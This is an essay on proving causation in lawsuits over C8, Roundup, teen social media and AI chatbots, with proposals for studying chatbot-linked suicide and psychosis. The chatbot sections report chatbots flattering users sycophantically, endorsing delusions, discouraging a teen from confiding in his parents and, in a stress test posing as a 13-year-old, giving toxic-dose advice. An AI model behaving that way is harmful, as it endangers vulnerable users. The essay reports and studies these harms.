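Later research has clearly confirmed only the link to cholesterol. The evidence for kidney cancer is fairly good but disputed, and the other four links remain plausible but not established. IARC nevertheless put C8 in Group 1, its highest class, because of strong evidence from animals and from research on how it acts in the body.

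"Limited" evidence does not contradict the panel, which required only that a link be more likely than not. But if each of the six findings had been only somewhat more likely than not, one or two would probably be wrong. The settlement did not account for possible errors, so a plaintiff with ulcerative colitis was as protected from challenges to the link as one with high cholesterol.

The National Academies also found sufficient evidence that PFAS reduce the growth of babies in the womb. In 2020, however, the panel's members suggested that the association with birth weight might have another explanation. If the National Academies is right, some families may have lost claims because the evidence came too late.

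### Glyphosate and the cancer agency

IARC's classification of glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, was not binding. In March 2015 IARC called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic to humans", while the EPA maintained that it was not likely to cause cancer. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell says this disagreement fuelled an unprecedented wave of lawsuits under state law. In 2018 the first jury to decide a case awarded a school groundskeeper $289 million, which courts later cut to $20.5 million. By 2025 Monsanto faced more than 100,000 plaintiffs, according to its petition (Monsanto, 2025).

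IARC's classification of glyphosate encouraged people to sue, but it was not enough to prove their cases. IARC had assessed only the hazard, meaning whether glyphosate could cause cancer at some dose. Judge Chhabria, who oversaw the federal cases, had to decide whether it could cause non-Hodgkin lymphoma at the doses people received. In 2018 he ruled that the classification was too limited and abstract to answer that question on its own. He let the cases continue because some of the plaintiffs' experts had done further analysis, though he thought it was a close decision.

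Studies of people exposed to glyphosate had mixed results. The Agricultural Health Study followed more than 54,000 American pesticide applicators and found no overall association with lymphoma. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues combined it with earlier studies and estimated that the most exposed people had 1.41 times the usual risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.13 to 1.75. If that estimate is right, exposure would account for only 29% of cases among those people by the standard formula. So a jury could reasonably accept that glyphosate causes lymphoma and still doubt that it caused a particular user's illness.

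Each side therefore had to argue general causation again at every trial. Juries went on to split almost evenly.

### The warning label and *Monsanto v. Durnell*

IARC's classification had more direct legal force in California. A state law, Proposition 65, requires officials to list substances that IARC has classified as causing cancer in humans or animals, and businesses must then warn consumers about them. California listed glyphosate in 2017. Farm groups and Monsanto sued, and a federal judge permanently blocked the warning requirement for glyphosate in 2020.

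The federal appeals court for the region upheld that decision in 2023, by two votes to one. Under the First Amendment, governments have more freedom to require companies to make statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial. The court held that a glyphosate warning did not qualify, because most regulators disagreed with IARC. California could keep glyphosate on its list but could not make sellers give the warning.

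John Durnell's case raised a different question, whether a jury could hold Monsanto liable for leaving a warning off Roundup. Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million for the company's failure to warn him. Legal Planet's *Roundup at the Supreme Court* (2026) says his claim stemmed largely from IARC's classification.

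Federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto could not change it without the agency's permission. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to two, that the approved label was a federal requirement, so a state claim that demanded a cancer warning conflicted with it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that the relevant federal requirement was the law's general ban on misleading or inadequate labels. She thought Missouri's rule added no further requirement because it required much the same thing.

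Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that the decision blocks the main argument in thousands of Roundup cases. Claims that do not depend on the label, such as claims that the product was badly designed, may survive.

The Court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. In 2022 another federal court had set aside the EPA's latest conclusion on cancer as poorly supported, but Durnell's claim still failed because the agency had approved the label. The EPA's view prevailed over IARC's because Congress had given the agency authority over labels. If Congress gave a federal agency similar power to approve safety warnings on chatbots, families could lose failure-to-warn claims in the same way, whatever a science panel had found.

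### What the promise changed and what it left open

No jury in the C8 cases had to decide whether the chemical could cause cancer, while Roundup juries repeatedly had to decide whether glyphosate could. Four of the five C8 plaintiffs in the trials described here won, and the jury that found for Abbott could not agree about the fifth, Swartz. DuPont's promise was probably one reason the plaintiffs won. Another was that they could show the company had known for decades that C8 was toxic to animals and had increased its discharges anyway.

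The promise did not make damages consistent. Three men with testicular cancer won $2 million, $5.1 million and $40 million in compensation for injuries that had the same alleged cause but differed in severity. The parties could also still dispute negligence, punitive damages and time limits.

Clearer drafting could have prevented some of the fighting. The C8 agreement did not specify whether experts could use a low dose to challenge the panel's findings, and DuPont contested the point from 2014 until the appeals court ruled in 2022. Under the 2020 Roundup plan, scientists would have set a threshold dose if they found that the product caused cancer. An agreement about chatbots would need a similar rule, or the parties could spend years arguing over whether a finding based on people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day also applies to someone who used it twice.

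## What happened when social media cases went ahead without a panel?

The social media lawsuits are the closest comparison for the chatbot cases. Teenagers, parents, school districts and states allege that companies designed Instagram, YouTube and similar apps to keep young people on them as long as possible, and that this damaged their mental health. As with chatbots, the products keep changing and the companies hold the records of how people use them. Nobody set up a science panel, so each side brought its own experts and juries chose between them.

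### Two verdicts in March 2026

In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. brought the first of the injury cases to reach a verdict. She had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood and blamed them for her depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, which left YouTube and Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, as the defendants.

California judges can exclude expert opinions that are speculative or have no reasonable basis, but they are not allowed to decide which of two competent experts is right. Judge Carolyn Kuhl let K.G.M.'s experts testify. One of them, the Stanford psychiatrist Anna Lembke, told the jury that social media can be addictive. The companies argued that K.G.M.'s troubles had other causes, including a difficult home life.

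On 25 March the jury found that the companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% from Meta and 30% from YouTube, and another $3 million in punitive damages.

A jury in Santa Fe had ruled against Meta the day before and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. New Mexico had accused the company of misleading the public about how safe its apps were for children. The state did not have to prove that Instagram had made any particular child ill, because the penalties were for breaking a consumer protection law. In August a New Mexico court also ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people.

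Neither verdict settles for other cases whether social media can injure teenagers. The Los Angeles jurors must have accepted that it can, since they found that it had injured one, but another jury could hear the same experts and disagree. The New Mexico verdict is even less informative about causation. It resembles the deception claims that states have now brought against OpenAI, which a state might win by showing what the company knew and said.

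### What the National Academies had concluded

A National Academies committee had already examined the evidence. Its December 2023 report, *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media "causes changes in adolescent health at the population level". The committee found signs of both harm and benefit, and wanted researchers to have better access to the companies' data.

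Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the conclusion to the US Senate in January 2024 as evidence against a causal link. But the committee had not ruled out a link, and the words "at the population level" matter a great deal in a lawsuit.

The committee's conclusion and the K.G.M. verdict can both be right. Suppose that 10% of teenagers would become depressed in a given period without an app, and that the app doubles the risk for a vulnerable 5% of all teenagers and doesn't affect the rest. Out of 1,000 teenagers, 50 are vulnerable, and the app raises the number of them who become depressed from 5 to 10. The total rises from 100 to 105, which a survey of the whole population could easily miss. Yet half of the depressed teenagers in the vulnerable group would not have become depressed without the app.

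The report was also only advisory, and neither Meta nor the plaintiffs had promised to accept its conclusions. Unlike the C8 panel, the committee did not do its own studies to fill the gaps it found.

### The states settle with Meta

A group of states sued Meta in federal court on 24 October 2023, alleging that it had ensnared young users, misled the public about the dangers and collected data from children under 13. Four of them (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) took the company to a bellwether trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. The parties expected the trial to last through October, but Meta settled after eight days (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

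Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment on the day the parties filed it, PPC Land reported. The judgment turns the settlement into an enforceable court order. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) sets out the legal test, which is whether a settlement is fair, reasonable and consistent with the law and public policy, so she did not have to decide whether Instagram harms teenagers. As evidence of fairness, the motion cites more than two years of negotiations involving lawyers and technical experts for all parties. Those experts helped to design the remedy but did not publish a finding on the science.

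Teenagers now face a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and a default block between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide the number of likes from users under 18, mute most notifications during school hours and improve its checks on users' ages. Most of the terms last ten years, but the time limit and the night block initially last five.

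### Why the reported totals differ

Published figures for Meta's maximum payment range from $16.68 billion to about $18 billion. Reuters' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026) gives the lowest figure, and Meta's announcement (2026) gives the highest. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) gives $17.1 billion and PPC Land $17.2 billion.

Texas accounts for most of the gap. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the state made its own deal with Meta for more than $1 billion, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) shows that Meta's figure covers both agreements. The counts of attorneys general also fit this explanation, since Meta lists 52, including the one for Texas, while California's announcement counts 51 without Texas. The smaller differences probably depend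 on which payments each source includes.

None of these totals is guaranteed. About $12 billion of the multistate money is certain, and Meta will owe roughly $5 billion more only if its rivals accept similar limits on teenagers and make comparable payments. Meta names YouTube and TikTok as the rivals, and Bansal and Hendrix's account of the settlement adds Snap. The rivals' limits would count whether they came from a settlement, voluntary compliance or a new law. The size of the payment therefore depends partly on what competitors and legislators do, but not on further evidence about harm.

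### What the auditor can find out

The settlement creates an independent auditor that superficially resembles a small science panel. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor, much as DuPont and the residents agreed on the C8 panel. The auditor will review Meta's compliance every year for five years. It can question staff, examine internal documents and raw data, and take concerns directly to the states. If it finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

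This is better access than most outside researchers have ever had to a social media company. But the auditor's task is to evaluate how Meta carries out the settlement, not to determine how Instagram affected teenagers before 2026. For example, Meta must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An auditor can check that figure against the company's logs, but meeting the target would not show whether fewer teenagers were depressed.

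In a discussion published as *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), law professor Matthew Lawrence read the settlement as requiring the auditor to check the steps Meta had promised, but leaving nobody to monitor the harm from compulsive use. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, said that some provisions rely on Meta's own definitions of harm. She wanted measures based on what users report, such as whether they sleep and concentrate better.

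Cooper also pointed out that the settlement does not rule out such measures. The states' committee and the auditor have to agree on a work plan, which could include measures of harm, and their first meeting is due within about 90 days. Much will depend on how hard the states push. Lawrence doubted that six offices with other duties would have the expertise to ask the right questions, and would have preferred a well-funded agency with a hundred staff.

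Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the underlying data. If so, outside scientists could not check the auditor's work or use it to study causation. The C8 panel also worked largely in private, but it published its findings.

In *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025), Nathaniel Lubin and colleagues had proposed a more ambitious remedy. They expected some of the lawsuits to succeed or settle, and suggested that the resulting court order or settlement include a transparent assessment of the product's effects on public health. This would measure the outcome that the states sued over and give a judge something to enforce if that outcome did not improve. Under the Meta settlement, a company meets its obligations by installing every promised feature,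 even if the outcome does not improve.

### The research foundation

Meta announced that the agreement would establish an independent foundation for research on social media, and that Meta would give the foundation data from users who consented. This could help with the causal question.

The consent judgment probably does not require the foundation. Cooper looked the day after the announcement and said she did not see a provision in the settlement that would lead to it. Meta's announcement also covered the Texas agreement, so the promise may come from there. If it is in neither document, it is a voluntary commitment that Meta could delay or shrink without violating a court order.

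Even a well-funded foundation might not get a representative sample, because teenagers who agree to share their records may differ from those who refuse. The most distressed users might be the least likely to take part. To check for such differences, as the C8 panel did, the foundation would need some information about the users who refuse.

The settlement could still produce useful evidence by accident. Its limits apply to users under 18 in 48 states, but not in Florida or New Mexico, which did not join. Unless Meta extends the limits there, researchers could compare changes in teenagers' sleep, or in hospital visits for self-harm, between Florida and the states that joined. New Mexico would be a poorer comparison because its courts have imposed their own remedies. Researchers could also compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds, since the two groups are similar in most ways but the 18-year-olds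 have no default limit.

Such studies would underestimate any effect, because parents can lift the limits and, according to Meta, teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. A finding of no improvement would therefore not show that Instagram is harmless. The studies would also test the effect of spending less time on the app, so we would learn little about the effect of what it shows teenagers.

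The states have enough money to pay for this research. One per cent of the guaranteed $12 billion would be $120 million, more than DuPont paid for the C8 survey and the panel's 12 studies combined. But the states can spend the payments largely as they choose. Lawrence compared this with the tobacco settlements of the 1990s, when some of the money went to police gymnasiums.

### Was it better not to wait for a panel?

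The states obtained enforceable limits two years and ten months after suing, while the C8 panel alone took about seven years. A child who was 13 when the states sued was 15 or 16 when they settled, and would have been about 20 after a process as long as the panel's. Meta has redesigned its apps repeatedly in the meantime, so a panel that took seven years might have reported on products that no longer existed.

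A default time limit that parents can remove is also a mild precaution, like a warning label, so under the cost rule it does not need strong evidence of causation. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, attributed the settlement to damaging trial evidence and pending legislation in California. A panel would not have created either pressure while it was still working.

Acting without a finding risks choosing the wrong remedy, though, because the right one depends on how the harm occurs. If teenagers suffer mainly because they lose sleep, a night block should help. If the main cause is the material that the app recommends, two hours a day of it may still hurt them. Cooper thought the settlement had missed its main target for this reason. Teenagers will still see a personalised feed unless they choose a chronological one, and few users change such settings. New Mexico's attorney general,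 Raúl Torrez, complained that the deal left out protections his state had already won at trial (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). A good study of which features cause the harm would have helped to settle these arguments.

The settlement also left most of the litigation in place, including thousands of suits by individuals and school districts that it does not directly affect, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Meta has separately settled with the school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, but the plaintiffs' lawyers said that 1,200 other districts remained, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit*. Unless the remaining cases settle too, the parties can keep paying experts to argue about general causation in one trial after another, as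 happened in the Roundup litigation.

This outcome may suit Meta better than a panel would, because the company can accept limits on teenagers' use and pay the states while still denying that its apps harmed anyone. A binding finding against Meta would have prevented it from using that defence in every remaining case.

A settlement can provide both quick protection and a scientific finding. Under the C8 settlement, local water systems were using filters more than four years before the panel announced its first link. The states could have asked Meta for both, with the time limits starting at once and a panel studying the harm afterwards. The states suing OpenAI could still do so, though they may have less time to prepare than the states that sued Meta had. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not have "5-7 years to drag out" their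 plans for protecting children and teenagers.

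## Can research show whether chatbots cause harm?

Nobody has yet shown whether chatbots make suicide more or less common. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that no study has followed young users over time to see how chatbot conversations affect their risk. The evidence on dependence and loneliness is better, because a questionnaire can measure both within weeks. Most of the evidence on delusions consists of accounts of individual patients.

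### Dependence and loneliness

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial so far, in which 2,028 adults in Britain talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal workings to make it more or less likely to seek friendship with users, and randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. Random assignment matters because lonely people might otherwise have chosen the friendlier versions.

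Participants with a friendlier chatbot felt six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and became keener to have an AI companion in future. Both effects were strongest at moderate friendliness. The friendlier versions lost much of their appeal over time, as their lead over the colder ones in engagement ratings fell from 11 points in the first session to four by the twentieth.

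Twenty-three percent of participants showed a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction, wanting something more while liking it less. The friendlier versions produced about one extra case for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics. These cases are a warning sign but don't amount to diagnoses, because the researchers based the category on participants' ratings of sadness and enjoyment.

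The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional health. The 95% confidence interval ran from -0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect over a month. But an average can hide harm to a few vulnerable people, and ten minutes of use on weekdays is very different from several hours every night. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without one. The researchers compared the participants with 1,506 people who had only one conversation, but did not assign people to the two groups at random.

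OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a trial with 981 people, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They varied whether participants typed or spoke to the chatbot, and whether they discussed personal matters. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Because participants chose how much to use it, the second result is no stronger evidence than a survey's. The trial also had no group that went without the chatbot, so changes in loneliness might have reflected wider trends, as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out.

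Longer studies have not used random assignment. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and those who continued had slightly lower well-being. The estimated effect of early intensive use on well-being through continued use was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey.

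Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots replaced time with other people, but the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time. Unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends before turning to a chatbot. A study of 3,843 adolescents, described by Diel and colleagues, supports that order. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

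### Delusions

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 people (0.013%) whose psychosis had apparently worsened through chatbot use. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 other patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned only ordinary chatbot use.

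This could mean that people are especially vulnerable when psychosis begins, or that doctors ask more questions about a new illness and are more likely to write down what they hear about chatbots. The search missed anyone whose doctor didn't ask or didn't record the answer, so the true number is probably higher.

Danish psychiatrists searched the records of roughly 54,000 patients, according to Futurism. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have had bad effects on 38 of these patients, most commonly involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The psychiatrists also found patients who used chatbots in possibly constructive ways, according to Healthcare in Europe. They stressed that they had not documented a causal link.

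A larger collection of cases comes from the Human Line Project, a support group that invited people to report harm on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these reports, about half of them from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and in half of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Four reports described suicides.

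In most reports that included a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and it also began letting ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. The timing suggests that these changes may have contributed to the harm. But the group collected its reports between August 2025 and February 2026, and people tend to report recent events, so a cluster in mid-2025 might have appeared without either change.

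### Why case reports cannot settle the matter

A case report describes someone who used a chatbot and became ill. To learn whether chatbots cause the illness, researchers also need to know how many users stayed well and how often people who do not use chatbots become ill. Case reports do not provide either number, whether there are 185 of them or 10,000.

Individual cases also tend to have several possible causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers, but when she reached hospital with delusions, she also had a fever and had gone a week without sleep. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted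 medical advice, but the doctors attributed his mania to drugs.

Case reports can be more persuasive when a disease rarely occurs without the exposure, as with coal miners' lung disease. Suicide and psychosis were common long before chatbots, so case reports of them are useful mainly as early warnings and as a source of ideas about how chatbots might cause harm.

Surveys that ask people to judge a chatbot's effect on them have similar limits. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Zuromski and colleagues describe another survey, of adult students who used an AI companion, in which 3% said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Both answers deserve attention, but neither survey could include anyone who had died.

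### How many users would die by suicide anyway?

OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. More than 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*. With a world population of a little over 8 billion, that is about 9 deaths per 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at the same rate, about 108,000 of them would die that way each year, or nearly 300 a day, even if the chatbot had no effect on any of them.

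The real figure could differ a lot from this estimate. Few users are young children, who almost never die by suicide, so the rate among users may be higher than the world average. Old people have high suicide rates and may use ChatGPT less, which would lower the rate. The people who use ChatGPT also change from week to week. But even half the estimate would be 54,000 deaths a year.

If one in 20 of the 108,000 told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts shortly before they died, there would be 5,400 such transcripts a year even if the chatbot caused none of the deaths. If ChatGPT instead raised every user's risk by 5%, it would cause 5,400 extra deaths a year, and many of the families might never look at the chat logs. We can therefore infer little from the number of lawsuits about the size of the harm, or whether there is any.

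The chatbot's messages are better evidence than the timing. A log in which it discourages a teenager from confiding in his parents would reasonably influence a jury, but the jury could not tell from it how many other teenagers received similar replies and came to no harm.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the groups overlap. These estimates do not show whether ChatGPT causes harm.

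The company warns that its system produces false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 1,000, false alarms would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%. More importantly, the figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused the users' distress. Bergson and colleagues consider their own 0.013% consistent with OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, but theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of users in a single week.

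### How large a study of suicide would have to be

Because suicide is rare, researchers need a very large study. Suppose that half the people in it use chatbots and half do not. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, the number of deaths they need is approximately

7.85 / (0.25 × (ln RR)²)

RR is the relative risk and ln is the natural logarithm. The 7.85 comes from the two chosen percentages, and the 0.25 is the exposed share multiplied by the unexposed share (0.5 × 0.5).

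Converting a number of deaths into a number of people requires a suicide rate. About 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. That is a little over 14 per 100,000, and the table uses 14. A person-year is one person followed for one year. The last column assumes a group the size of the C8 survey, which would have about ten suicides a year.

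| Relative risk | Deaths needed | Person-years needed | Years needed with a C8-sized group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 65 | 0.5 million | 7 |
| 1.5 | 191 | 1.4 million | 20 |
| 1.2 | 945 | 6.8 million | 98 |
| 1.1 | 3,457 | 24.7 million | 358 |

Even an RR of 1.1 would mean almost 11,000 extra deaths a year across ChatGPT's users, on the assumptions above. Studies also have to include more deaths to detect an effect when exposure is less common. If only 10% of the group used chatbots heavily, detecting an RR of 1.5 for heavy use would take about 530 deaths instead of 191.

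A study of whether chatbots contribute to suicide has to link the companies' usage logs to death registers and hospital records. A local survey can't replace those records, because a panel couldn't recruit the millions of participants needed and people who have died can't answer follow-up questions. Without the linked data, a panel could still study loneliness, dependence and suicidal thoughts, but it would almost certainly have to report "too little evidence" on deaths.

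Researchers could compare the chats of each user who died with those of four living users of the same age and sex. About 240 deaths and 960 living users would be enough to detect a relative risk of 1.5, meaning a 50% higher risk. To find that many deaths, researchers would have to check about 1.7 million users against a death register for a year, but they would need to study only 1,200 people's chats closely.

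### Distressed people may seek out chatbots

A large study can still mislead if heavy chatbot users were already more distressed than other people. Suppose that 10% of heavy users are in serious distress, compared with 5% of everyone else, and that people in serious distress die by suicide at ten times the rate of people who are not. Even if chatbots had no effect, heavy users would have 1.3 times the suicide rate of other people. Adding more participants would make the wrong answer look more certain. The same problem could hide a benefit if chatbots helped people who were already at high risk.

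Health records help because they show diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays from before a person began using a chatbot. Researchers can also compare weeks when a person used a chatbot heavily with weeks when the same person used it little, so that lasting differences between people, such as family history, do not affect the result. The comparison can still mislead, because someone may use a chatbot more in weeks when their mood is getting worse.

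Changes that users did not choose are therefore more informative. OpenAI launched a teenage version of ChatGPT in August 2026, which allows the same comparison between 17- and 18-year-olds as Meta's new limits. If hospital visits for self-harm then fell among 17-year-old users but not among 18-year-old users, it would be hard to attribute the difference to troubled people seeking out the product. OpenAI would have to know users' ages fairly accurately, since a 17-year-old who claims to be 20 would end up in the wrong group.

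### Models change and exposure is hard to define

OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version behaved as the company wanted 77% of the time, and the October version did so 91% of the time. OpenAI chose both the conversations and the standard. Still, the test shows how much a product can change in less than two months, while a study may take years.

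Companies can address part of this problem by recording which model wrote each message. If a model were in use for only six months, a study would need about 2.7 million of its users to detect an RR of 1.5. That is less than 0.25% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

Researchers can also study features that many models share, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs or remembering earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a single scale of friendship-seeking behaviour. A panel that linked harm to a certain level of that behaviour could apply the finding to a new model by rating it on the same scale.

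This also makes it easier to decide what counts as exposure. Measuring exposure by hours of use would group a programmer who works with a chatbot all day with someone who discusses suicide with one every night. Studying single messages is not enough either. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, so the order and length of conversations may matter. Because the effects in the British trial peaked at moderate friendliness, a study that assumed that harm rises steadily with dose could miss the most harmful level.

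A sensible study would measure exposure to chatbots in a few ways, such as weekly hours, the share of conversation about emotional subjects and the number of replies that endorse a delusion or a suicide plan. The researchers should publish these measures before seeing who came to harm, because if they chose from many afterwards, they could find one that was linked to harm only by chance. More than one person should rate each conversation, without knowing the outcome, because raters can disagree. The clinicians who rated model responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

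### Linking the data without exposing users

Conversations about suicide are about as private as data can be, and some users would stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought researchers might read along. A study can limit what anyone sees by splitting the work:

1. The company sends an independent data centre its users' identities and dates of use, but no conversations.
2. The data centre matches the identities with death and hospital records, then selects the users who came to harm and a comparison group.
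3. The company supplies those users' conversations to the data centre, which removes names and other identifying details.
4. Raters classify the conversations on the centre's computers without knowing who came to harm.
5. Researchers receive the ratings and the outcomes, but not the text.

The comparison group also keeps the company from using the request to work out which users had died. If it knew, it could delete or reinterpret their logs.

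Getting users' consent is harder. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial in which OpenAI and MIT obtained explicit consent to analyse individual participants' data. If 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users agreed to something similar, researchers would have 12 million people, enough for the calculations above. But the volunteers might differ from other users, and the most distressed might refuse. An ethics board can sometimes waive consent for research on existing records, as one did for the Vanderbilt study. Waiving consent for research on private conversations would be a much bigger step and would probably need a new law in many countries.

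Linkage would also miss people who share accounts or give false names. Smaller studies can avoid some of these problems by working directly with patients. Zuromski and colleagues suggest following teenagers who have been in hospital for suicidal thoughts and asking them short questions about their mood several times a day. The teenagers could download and share their own chat logs, or use a version of the chatbot run by the researchers. Such a study would have too few deaths to analyse, but it could show whether suicidal thoughts tend to rise before or after conversations with a chatbot.

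### Where chatbots are easier to study than chemicals

The C8 panel had to estimate people's past exposure from blood samples, old addresses and water records. A chatbot company can have a copy of every message, along with the time and the model used. Toxicologists rarely have such an exact record of exposure, but it is useful only if the company keeps it.

Companies can also run randomized experiments that would be unethical with a chemical like C8. A company can give a new safeguard to a random half of its users before giving it to the rest. This is ethically easier than most experiments on harm because nobody receives a worse product than the existing one. The experiment would compare two versions of a chatbot rather than a chatbot with none, but the comparison between versions is more useful for lawsuits that blame a particular design.

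The experiment should count hospital visits and deaths, not just suicidal messages. Users may stop mentioning suicide once they learn that a cautious chatbot responds to every mention with a helpline number. The company would then record fewer suicidal messages even if its users were no better off.

Trials also suit chatbots better than they suit social media. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials work well for outcomes that depend on one person but poorly for effects that spread through a network. A teenager who leaves Instagram may still suffer if all her friends stay on it. A conversation with a chatbot usually involves one person, so people in a trial's two groups are less likely to affect each other.

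Finally, researchers can test a chatbot with invented users, which puts no one at risk. Zuromski and colleagues describe a test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful answers 44% of the time, including advice on toxic doses of common medicines. Another study found that unsafe content increased as conversations went on. These tests serve a similar purpose to animal experiments on chemicals. They show how harm could occur but not how many people it affects, because real users may ignore bad advice.

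If a company keeps its old models, researchers can test the one a person used before dying. A model can answer the same message differently each time, so a single rerun would prove little, but hundreds could show whether a harmful reply was typical or rare.

### Using the research in court

*Science and Causality in Technology Litigation* (Matias and Penney, 2025) discusses how courts can use such evidence. Experiments usually test what will happen if something changes, while courts usually have to decide why something has already happened. According to Iyer (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Litigation and Science*, Matias and Penney recommend combining randomised trials, simulations and studies of past events to connect the two questions.

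They also recommend building a chain of evidence from general to specific causation, with different experts for each part. In a chatbot case, a population study might show that long conversations with a sycophantic model raise the risk of delusions. The logs could show that the plaintiff had such conversations, and a psychiatrist could assess other possible causes. Any gap would weaken the case, but no single expert would have to prove the whole case.

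Matias and Penney warn that calls for more research can help companies put off fixing a problem for decades. This is a serious objection to waiting for a study of millions of people, but a regulator doesn't have to wait. It can require a warning or an inexpensive safeguard on weaker evidence, and introducing the safeguard at random would produce better evidence. Matias and Penney also point out that some companies avoid research that might reveal harm. If a company could have linked its logs to health records and chose not to, the lack of proof against it should count little in its favor.

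### Driverless cars are easier to judge

It is much easier to determine whether a product causes harm when both exposure and harm are easy to count, as they are with driverless cars. A company knows how many miles its cars have driven. Most serious crashes leave a police report, and the car's cameras usually show what happened, so finding out whether a car hit a pedestrian doesn't require a large population study.

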